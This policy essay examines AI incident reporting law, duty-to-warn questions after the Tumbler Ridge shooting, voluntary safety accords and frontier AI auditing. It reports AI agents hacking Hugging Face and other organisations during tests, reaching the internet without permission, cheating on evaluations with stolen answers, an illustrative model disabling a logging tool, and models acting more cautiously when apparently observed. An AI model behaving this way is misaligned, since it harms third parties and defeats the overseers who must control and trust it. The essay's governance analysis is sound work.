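While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, they broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to the commentator thezvi in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, Hugging Face had told the authorities before OpenAI came forward.

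OpenAI disclosed the incident promptly once its own alarms went off on 19 July. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and told Hugging Face and the public the day after that. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The managers who dealt with a related fault in early July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed. OpenAI now calls the episode a "warning shot".

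Somebody at OpenAI therefore had a warning roughly six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and more than three weeks before the Medicare breach. A law whose deadline runs from when "the developer" discovers an incident has to specify whose knowledge counts.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, asked whether the laws of California, New York and Illinois would have required the incident to be reported. The laws share one definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds. Three kinds require physical harm or enormous damage, neither of which occurred, so only the fourth, a model deceiving its developer, could have applied.

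Arnold and Llerena think that parts of the law's deception test may be met. The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass an evaluation with stolen answers, and OpenAI had not designed the evaluation to provoke an attack on a real company. But the agents may have used every means available without hiding anything. The law also requires the behaviour to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to satisfy, since the damage was small and nobody was physically hurt.

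Their criticism of the definition is persuasive. Officials usually can't tell whether a model deceived anyone, or how much more dangerous it is than people had thought, until someone has investigated. A reporting law is supposed to start that investigation, but under these laws the developer has no duty to report until it has settled those questions.

### Why the European duty may not have applied

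OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the European Union's AI Office, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the company may not have had to. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents", but defines the term only for AI systems, meaning models set up for a particular use. Legislators wrote that definition before they added the rules on models and did not adapt it.

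Under the definition, an incident is serious if it leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure in EU law, and nothing public suggests a serious enough violation of fundamental rights. That leaves only harm to property, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

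The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that treat a serious cybersecurity breach "related to the model" as a serious incident. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, contains similar wording. The more sensible reading is that this wording covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, because the reporting duty exists to alert regulators to dangerous models. LawAI supports this reading by pointing out that one of the Commission's own examples is a model that copies itself out of a secure environment. But a company could still argue that the wording covers only attacks on a model, and neither document binds a court.

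The Act may not cover the model that did most of the damage, because it applies to models on the EU market and this was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. LawAI relies on the involvement of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, shortly before the break-in. The reporting duty extends to incidents to which a model contributes indirectly, and a report triggered by Sol would then have to describe the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the incident.

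These doubts may already have affected what companies tell regulators. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded a public registry for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of software packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and LawAI notes that the company has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach.

### Anthropic looks through its own records

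Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to check whether anything similar had happened in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. By 24 July, the second day of the review, Anthropic had identified three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations, the earliest in April. In the worst incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's working data.

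Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything. Anthropic does not mention reporting to a government in the account. California's law probably did not require it to, since nobody was hurt and Claude had not tried to deceive Anthropic.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misconduct by the models. It had told Claude that the tests were simulations without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open. This explanation is fair but incomplete, because one of the three models carried on after recognising that its target was real. When Anthropic later ran newer models through a simulated version of one incident, they took harmful actions less often, though still at what it called "concerning rates".

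Anthropic told the victims far sooner after discovery than OpenAI told Australia. But evidence of the earliest incident had been in Anthropic's files since April, and it took only two days to find once somebody looked. A deadline that runs from discovery gives a company no reason to look for incidents, and may even reward a company that doesn't.

### What OpenAI has published since

Some incidents became public only because journalists found them. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. According to Nolan (2026) in Fortune, OpenAI confirmed this after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company then accepted that such incidents called for more openness.

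OpenAI now keeps a public record, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, in which it ranks the Hugging Face incident as the most severe case it has identified. It adds that security breaches are only one form the problem can take.

A company that publishes its failures looks worse than a rival that publishes none, however many the rival has had. Arnold and Llerena argue that the companies that disclose the most under voluntary reporting attract the most scrutiny. Requiring every developer to disclose its failures would remove this disadvantage.

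### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a user who went on to carry out the Tumbler Ridge shooting on 10 February 2026. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the company's rules and closed the account. They decided not to tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was OpenAI's threshold at the time. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account and reported that one to the police too.

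British Columbia's premier, David Eby, suggested that OpenAI might have had a chance to prevent the attack. Outsiders can't determine whether it did, because neither the company nor the authorities had published the conversations by April 2026. Even if police had received a warning in June 2025, they might have found no grounds to act.

Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. Two days later its vice president for global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to the minister for AI to set out what would change. OpenAI had loosened its criteria some months earlier, so that reviewers could refer a user who had not mentioned a target, a method or a time. It said it would now refer the account it had closed under those looser criteria. At the ministers' request, it promised direct points of contact with Canadian police. It also promised to get better at spotting banned users who return and to review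 the thresholds its software uses.

The ministers obtained a channel to the company and a set of promises. But OpenAI still sets the threshold and could raise it again without breaking any commitment in the letter that a Canadian court would enforce.

### Would a therapist have had to speak?

American courts dealt with a similar problem half a century ago. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told the people treating him that he intended to kill a woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. They asked the campus police to detain him, but the police found him rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he later killed her.

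In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that when a therapist determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable person, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Under current California law, therapists can meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that only allow therapists to disclose a threat, and four that have done neither.

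Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks that courts could extend the principle to AI companies. The case is strongest where a company's staff have read the conversations and discussed whether to call the police, as OpenAI's did, because the company then has the kind of special knowledge that *Tarasoff* depends on. The requirement of an identifiable victim fits less well, because Poddar named the woman he meant to kill, while a chatbot user may talk about violence in general. If the Tumbler Ridge attacker named nobody, even a therapist who had heard the same things might have had no duty under *Tarasoff*, though OpenAI's current criteria go further than the court did.

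Lior also argues that a duty to warn would cause less conflict in software than in therapy, because the law gives less protection to what users tell a chatbot than to what patients tell a therapist. This seems a weak basis for the duty. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, often believing no one else will read it, and legislators might reasonably decide to protect those conversations.

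False alarms are a much bigger problem for a company with millions of users than for a therapist with a few dozen patients. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning serious violence. The software catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one harmless user in 10,000. That is about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged users is dangerous. If human reviewers then dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms and only nine of the real cases, the police would receive about 181 names, and about 100 of them would belong to harmless users.

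These numbers are invented, and the assumption about the reviewers is generous, since even trained psychotherapists struggle to predict violence. Armed officers would visit some of the 100 people because of a short story or a bad joke. A company that fears lawsuits over attacks it missed, but not over mistaken referrals, will refer even more people.

A broad duty would have other drawbacks. It could let the police obtain private conversations from companies that they would otherwise need a warrant to read, which Lior says might in some cases violate the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. It could also lead companies to stop monitoring in the hope of avoiding liability for what they never saw, though Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness as a defence.

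Self-harm is even harder to handle, because there is no third party to warn. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini encouraged his son to kill himself. According to the complaint, the son's account drew 38 flags in five weeks, and Google never restricted it. Lior suggests that adult users might name an emergency contact, which would often be better than sending the police to someone in despair.

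A narrow duty to report would avoid the worst of these problems. If trained reviewers conclude that a user poses a serious and credible threat to someone's life, the company should have to tell the police, whether or not the user has named a victim. The law should protect companies that report someone in good faith and turn out to be wrong, but penalise those that ignore their reviewers' conclusions or stop reviewing to avoid having to report.

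### Lessons from aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration responded with a programme for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over receiving the reports. It removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation, though not for a crime or an accident. A separate rule requires the aircraft's operator to notify federal investigators of an accident immediately.

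AI law could copy this division. Break-ins at other organisations and thefts of model weights resemble accidents, and developers should have to report each one. LawAI's recommendations for amending California's law would require these reports whether or not harm followed, and would also cover any case in which a model gets round its developer's controls. LawAI prefers rules based on events that anyone can observe to tests of deception or catastrophic risk, because developers would have to guess whether an incident met those tests. California's governor has already ordered officials to propose a new definition that covers incidents like the one involving Hugging Face.

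Under LawAI's rule, OpenAI would have had to report the unauthorised internet access of late May, before either of the summer's most serious breaches. The official who received the report might have missed its importance, as OpenAI's managers did, but the team that saw the problem would have had to tell somebody outside the team.

METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and a regulator that received a separate report of every attempt would soon stop reading them. A better approach would treat minor evasions like near misses in aviation and let developers report them together at regular intervals, as Arnold and Llerena suggest for some information. LawAI also proposes letting California's Office of Emergency Services add categories by regulation, and covering all of a frontier developer's models. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the internal model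 in the Hugging Face attack was large enough for the current law to apply.

Arnold and Llerena propose a short first notice, followed by a full report once the company has dealt with the emergency. They think many incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, could allow a fairly relaxed timetable. That may suit a regulator studying the causes, but a victim needs to know sooner. Hugging Face spent the days after 16 July investigating an attack by an unknown intruder, and Services Australia had a security hole to close. A developer should tell the victim as soon as it knows, and the regulator within a few days. LawAI would pair any deadline with a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company could not delay its report by failing to look for incidents.

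Australia's experience shows why the law must also name a recipient. Reports should go to an office staffed at all hours and, when the victim is abroad, to both that country's government and the developer's own. The office also needs power to act, since campus police knew about Poddar, but he still killed Tarasoff. LawAI's proposal would let the Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony, and would require developers to keep evidence for five years.

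The office should also be able to warn other developers, which California's law does not allow. The events of July suggest such warnings could be valuable. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find three incidents within days, and OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in the review that followed the Hugging Face incident.

Aviation's protections for people who report incidents will need some changes to work for AI developers. An airline pilot can stay anonymous among tens of thousands of others, but only about five companies train frontier models, so a useful description of an incident will often reveal which one was involved. Developers would therefore have to rely more on immunity than on anonymity. The EU's Code of Practice already states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and LawAI raises the possibility of a full safe harbour, in which a company that reports an incident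 would not face sanctions.

Such a safe harbour should protect a company from regulatory penalties but not from victims' compensation claims, and a company that delays reporting should lose that protection. It should also let a company correct an early report without punishment. OpenAI said it held back from telling Australia because its investigation was unfinished, and allowing corrections would remove that reason for waiting.

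## How well do voluntary safety commitments by AI developers work?

Congress has passed no law requiring AI developers to report dangers, so the US government relies largely on their voluntary safety commitments. Companies have kept some of these commitments and neglected others, often those that cost a lot or that outsiders can't check. In September 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers over the summer, the government responded with another set of voluntary commitments from developers.

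### What the companies signed

President Trump signed the September accord on 29 September 2026 with six executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not sign, though he appears with them in a photograph from that day in KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026).

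Each company made four commitments, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

- It will run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
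- It will empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- It will work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who will make a separate assessment of the controls.
- It will have an independent committee of its board oversee all this and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law one day.

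The government announced no means of enforcing the voluntary accord on AI standards that top tech firms signed. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". He expected it to hold because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong and the firms would be "policing each other", he told reporters, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

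### The task force and its dates

Five days later Trump announced the SI Force, named after "super intelligence", the term he wants the government to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs the group. The vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's technology work (Riley, 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

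The SI Force has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the 120 days began on 15 October, when members adopted their charter, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. It will cover how the government handles disclosures of security breaches, and recommendations will follow on how agencies can use their existing powers to respond better. The members also asked the president's science council to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

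The SI Force is not a regulator, and under its charter it must plan for threats while "preventing overregulation". Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". An official with those instructions may still press companies hard on security, but he must also prevent overregulation, and the two goals will sometimes conflict.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the SI Force and the six companies agreed on some. Stan and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* give the details.

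| Commitment | What the companies agreed on 3 December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Who judges whether the standards are high enough |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Whether it can stop a training run or a launch |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | When the audit must end and who may read it |
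| Board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | What happens if it doesn't meet, or finds a failure |

A company could meet every deadline in the accord without anyone finishing an audit. For example, it could sign a contract with an auditor and publish a roadmap on December 31, then hold a board meeting in January with no audit for the directors to read. It would also face no penalty for missing a deadline. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord names no auditors. Whether an auditor can be independent of a developer that pays it is also a difficult question.

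The reports go to the company's own board. None of the four commitments requires a company to report anything to the government or the public. In Bovens's terms, the forum that questions and judges the company is part of the company.

### What became of the promises of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Four of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, later signed the September accord. Nvidia and seven others joined in September 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth in 2024. They promised to:

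- test models before release, partly with outside experts
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect the weights of unreleased models
- help outsiders find and report flaws
- give people a way to tell when content is AI-generated
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- research the risks AI poses to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

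*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score sixteen companies on public evidence that they had met their commitments. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

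The scores measure what outsiders can confirm. A company that scored zero for protecting its weights may have had excellent security and published nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. A company could also score well by publishing a policy that its staff ignore. A government that has only public information can't tell a company with good but secret security from one with none. Wang and her colleagues therefore recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify. The September accord does not require this, and its four commitments don't mention the theft of weights, which had the worst result in the study.

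OpenAI scored high on compliance, but a company can do most of what it promised and still fail badly at something the promise left out. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal. The 2023 promise to test models covered what companies did before a release, but these breaches came from a test and an internal agent. The accord is better on this point because its controls apply during training as well as after launch and specifically cover hacking.

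### Seoul, 2024

The commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were stricter on paper than the September accord, which does not oblige a company to stop developing or deploying a model. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later reached twenty. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

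Twelve companies went on to publish frameworks. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit, missed its own May 2025 deadline for a revised version, and published one in August. Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues graded all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52 per cent, so the difficulty of the subject can't fully explain the low scores.

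Besides lacking numerical limits on risk, nearly all the frameworks failed to specify the capabilities at which the company would pause development. This undermines the main promise companies made in Seoul, to stop at a limit, because a company can hardly break that promise if it never says what the limit is.

The companies had also promised to be open about how they carried out the Seoul commitments, except where this would reveal sensitive commercial information. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published a document on its safety testing about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments. Google, which had called the release experimental, said it was keeping its promises. Both sides had an arguable reading of the text, and no one was responsible for settling the dispute.

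### Why a firm might keep an expensive promise

Developers have selfish reasons to be careful, including their reputations. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Banks and hospitals won't want to buy from a company whose AI agents hack other people's systems. The day before the pact was signed, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which shows that a firm will sometimes accept a delay without a legal order. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

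Lawsuits are another reason. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the plaintiffs argue that the company can't defend itself by saying the model acted on its own. Anthropic warned prospective investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A public promise can increase this risk, since the FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers about its practices. Deception is harder to prove when the promise is vague. A court would struggle to say when a company's controls had stopped being "robust", the word the accord uses.

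A firm may also behave well because it fears that a scandal will lead to regulation. That fear depends on whether politicians seem willing to regulate. A few hours before he signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, from which the companies could infer that they had little to fear from him if they broke it. The Democrats' victory in November and the three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model have made the threat of regulation more credible, although Trump could veto all three bills.

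### What a rival does to the calculation

Suppose two firms compete for $240 million in profit. Both have promised to test a new model for an extra month, which would cost each firm $20 million. Breaking the promise avoids that cost but exposes a firm to lawsuits and lost customers that later cost it $40 million on average. If both firms launch together, they split the profit equally. If only one skips the extra month, it launches first and takes $40 million of its rival's share. The table shows what each firm ends up with, in millions of dollars.

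| | Firm B keeps its promise | Firm B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps its promise | A gets 100, B gets 100 | A gets 60, B gets 120 |
| Firm A breaks its promise | A gets 120, B gets 60 | A gets 80, B gets 80 |

Firms A and B face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. A earns more by breaking its promise to run the tests, whether B keeps its own promise (120 against 100) or breaks it (80 against 60). B faces the same choice, so both firms skip the tests and earn 80 each, when they could have earned 100 each by keeping their promises.

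These numbers are invented, but they show how competition can lead a firm to break a safety promise even when reputation and liability would otherwise be enough to make it careful. Without a rival, either firm would keep the promise, because testing costs $20 million and skipping it costs $40 million. With a rival, a firm breaks the promise because it can take customers from a competitor that keeps it.

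A modest penalty would change the outcome. Breaking the promise gains a firm $60 million ($20 million in saved costs and $40 million in extra business) and loses it $40 million, so a further expected loss of just over $20 million would be enough to deter it. The fine would have to be larger if the firm might not be caught. If the authorities detected one broken promise in four, the fine would have to exceed $80 million. If better audits let them detect half, a fine of just more than $40 million would be enough. The September accord will produce audits but has no fines, so an audit could deter a firm only if the findings reached customers, courts or investors, which the accord doesn't require.

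Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes keep their promises without the threat of fines. If B responds to a broken promise by breaking its own from then on, A gains $20 million once and loses $20 million in every later round. Most firms would consider that a bad trade. This is roughly what Trump meant by companies policing each other. But it works only if companies can see each other's conduct, and rivals can't see most of what they promised in September. It also fails if a firm thinks the next model will decide the whole race, because then it expects no later rounds.

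Developers' own policies show how competition puts pressure on voluntary commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. Both companies were open about these changes. A promise to be careful only as long as competitors are can be sensible, but each company then needs a reliable way to find out what the others are doing.

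In September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers slow down together, and Altman and Musk supported him. In the table, this would mean moving to the top left corner at the same time. Clayton rejected the idea, saying "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy", and Trump described AI as a race with China that has no second place. A Chinese developer that had signed nothing could gain from an American slowdown. That objection is much weaker against enforcing the accord, because the accord contains no slowdown and six American companies have already said they will carry it out.

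### When competitors did police each other

American nuclear utilities set up a private body to inspect one another's plants in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how the utilities came to believe that one more serious accident anywhere could ruin them all. Trump's theory of the accord is similar. Rees thought the arrangement had made plants much safer.

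The nuclear industry's private safety inspectors had help from the state. They criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its managers did little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The private inspectors then took their complaints to the utility's board, and its top executives soon left. Most utilities were also local monopolies at the time, so those that took more care did not lose customers to less careful ones. AI developers have no regulator that can shut them down and no protected markets.

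### The case for pledges

Companies know more about their models than anyone else. Trump gave this as a reason for leaving the work to them, saying "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety.

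Pledges can also take effect sooner than laws. The companies are due to have auditors and internal teams in place 93 days after signing, while most duties in the proposed SAFE AI Act would begin 18 months after it became law. This speed has some value because AI policy recommendations can quickly become outdated. House Speaker Mike Johnson has described those of the House AI task force as "rendered obsolete".

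Voluntary commitments can also serve as drafts for legislation. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul became compulsory for the largest developers in California and for developers of the most powerful models in the European Union. Legislators could require these frameworks because several companies had already shown that they could write them. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start. Congress will be able to learn from the 2027 audits what to copy or avoid, provided someone outside the companies gets to see them.

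The argument from knowledge is weaker than it looks, because what a company's engineers know doesn't always shape its decisions. On the day the accord was signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. An internal team that reports to the board could help, but OpenAI's board had set up an independent safety committee with the power to delay a launch in 2024, two years before the accord. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before.

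### Who decides, and who takes the blame

Critics object that the government has left the important decisions to the companies. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" when the consequences of failures would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that drives unsafe decisions. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) takes the middle position that the accord can succeed only if backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight. The payoff table supports that view, since under its payoffs firms have a reason to want a rule that also binds their rivals.

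Supporters answer that the accord rightly places responsibility on the companies. The companies wrote that each of them is "responsible for developing its own technology safely", and David Sacks, who advises the SI Force, praised them for "accepting responsibility". A company can take responsibility for an ordinary accident, such as a break-in that harms a few customers, who can sue, but not for a disaster. It can pay compensation only up to what it owns, and the public pays the rest. The government also has to run the hospitals and restore the electricity.

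The president made the political part of this problem worse for himself by signing the accord and saying that "it really is a form of protection". If a model from one of the six companies causes a catastrophe in 2027, voters will reasonably ask him what he did to prevent it. Under the accord, he could not have ordered the company to stop the launch, and he might never have seen the auditor's report. Government testers may have examined the model, but only if the company agreed.

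The government could reduce this risk without waiting for Congress. In its February report, the SI Force could ask the six companies to set a date for finishing their first audits, to give officials a copy, and to let auditors warn the government directly if they find a serious danger that the board has not dealt with. None of this would slow a company whose controls work. The companies could refuse, and the SI Force could then publicly name those that did.

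## Can auditors paid by developers do the state's checking?

The six companies that signed the September accord have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

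Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and stands to gain from stricter rules, but experience in other industries supports her. Auditors chosen and paid by the company they audit have often reported what it wanted. In one large experiment, auditors reported far more honestly once someone else chose them, paid them and rechecked their work.

### What an auditor would examine

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed plan for auditing frontier developers. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have a stake in the idea. Under the plan, auditors would check whether a company's safety claims are true and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover criminal misuse of models, unintended model behaviour, theft of weights or data, and harms such as emotional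 dependence on a chatbot.

They argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can still mislead people about the developer. A company may tightly control its best-known product while running an internal model with wider permissions and fewer safeguards. It may give a model a new tool a month after the audit. Or it may protect its public service well but leave its training computers exposed to thieves.

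To avoid such mistakes, auditors need much more than a customer's access. They can use a version of the model without safeguards to find out the worst it could do if the safeguards failed. Records of how the company used its chips may reveal an undisclosed training run. Auditors also need incident reports, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, puts the interviews first. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none.

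Companies have good reasons to worry about leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops, and run their tests in a secure computing environment. This environment can also stop the company from watching the tests and training its next model on the questions.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much they can prove. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

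| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit can detect | What it would miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with one system and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000; possible now |
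| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with partial access to model internals, safety documents and staff in several departments | Careless work; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to every model and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
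| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

Auditors at each level would have written a different report on Heron, the imaginary model whose agent switched off a logging tool in May. An AAL-1 auditor testing the version due for release in July would probably have discovered its ability to find software flaws, but would have had no particular reason to hear about the logging tool. An AAL-2 auditor would have asked about past incidents and sampled the logs, and would have had a fair chance of learning what happened. Only an AAL-3 auditor could have expected to notice the missing log entries at the time and to know that Heron was already working on its successor.

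Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Both levels assume the company is not deliberately deceiving the auditor. That assumption may be acceptable to a bank choosing a supplier, but a state that wanted audits to replace its own inspectors would need at least AAL-3.

Audits are limited much more by access and skilled people than by money. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $5 million annual audit would cost 0.025 per cent of revenue. At the end of 2025, specialist organisations and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier models.

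### How far auditors have got

Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer. Companies negotiated a separate, confidential contract with each evaluator. Evaluators usually tested a model once, although its developer might change it soon afterwards. Nobody had publicly assessed a frontier company's safety culture.

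Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models among the first audits to reach AAL-1. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's October 2026 assessment covered AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research, a narrower question than whether the company is safe.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised to go further by placing outside evaluators inside the company. They could publish their findings, and Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among the staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo expects auditors who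 befriend staff at Friday drinks to find it hard to criticise them.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few people, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. Gyges quotes a disclosure that METR, to its credit, made about itself: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Amodei compares his plan to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but those supervisors work for a regulator, and a bank cannot send them away because it dislikes a report.

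Even a perfectly independent auditor may measure slightly better behaviour than the public will get. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they appear to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field did not really know how to solve this problem.

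### Private certifiers and a shield from lawsuits

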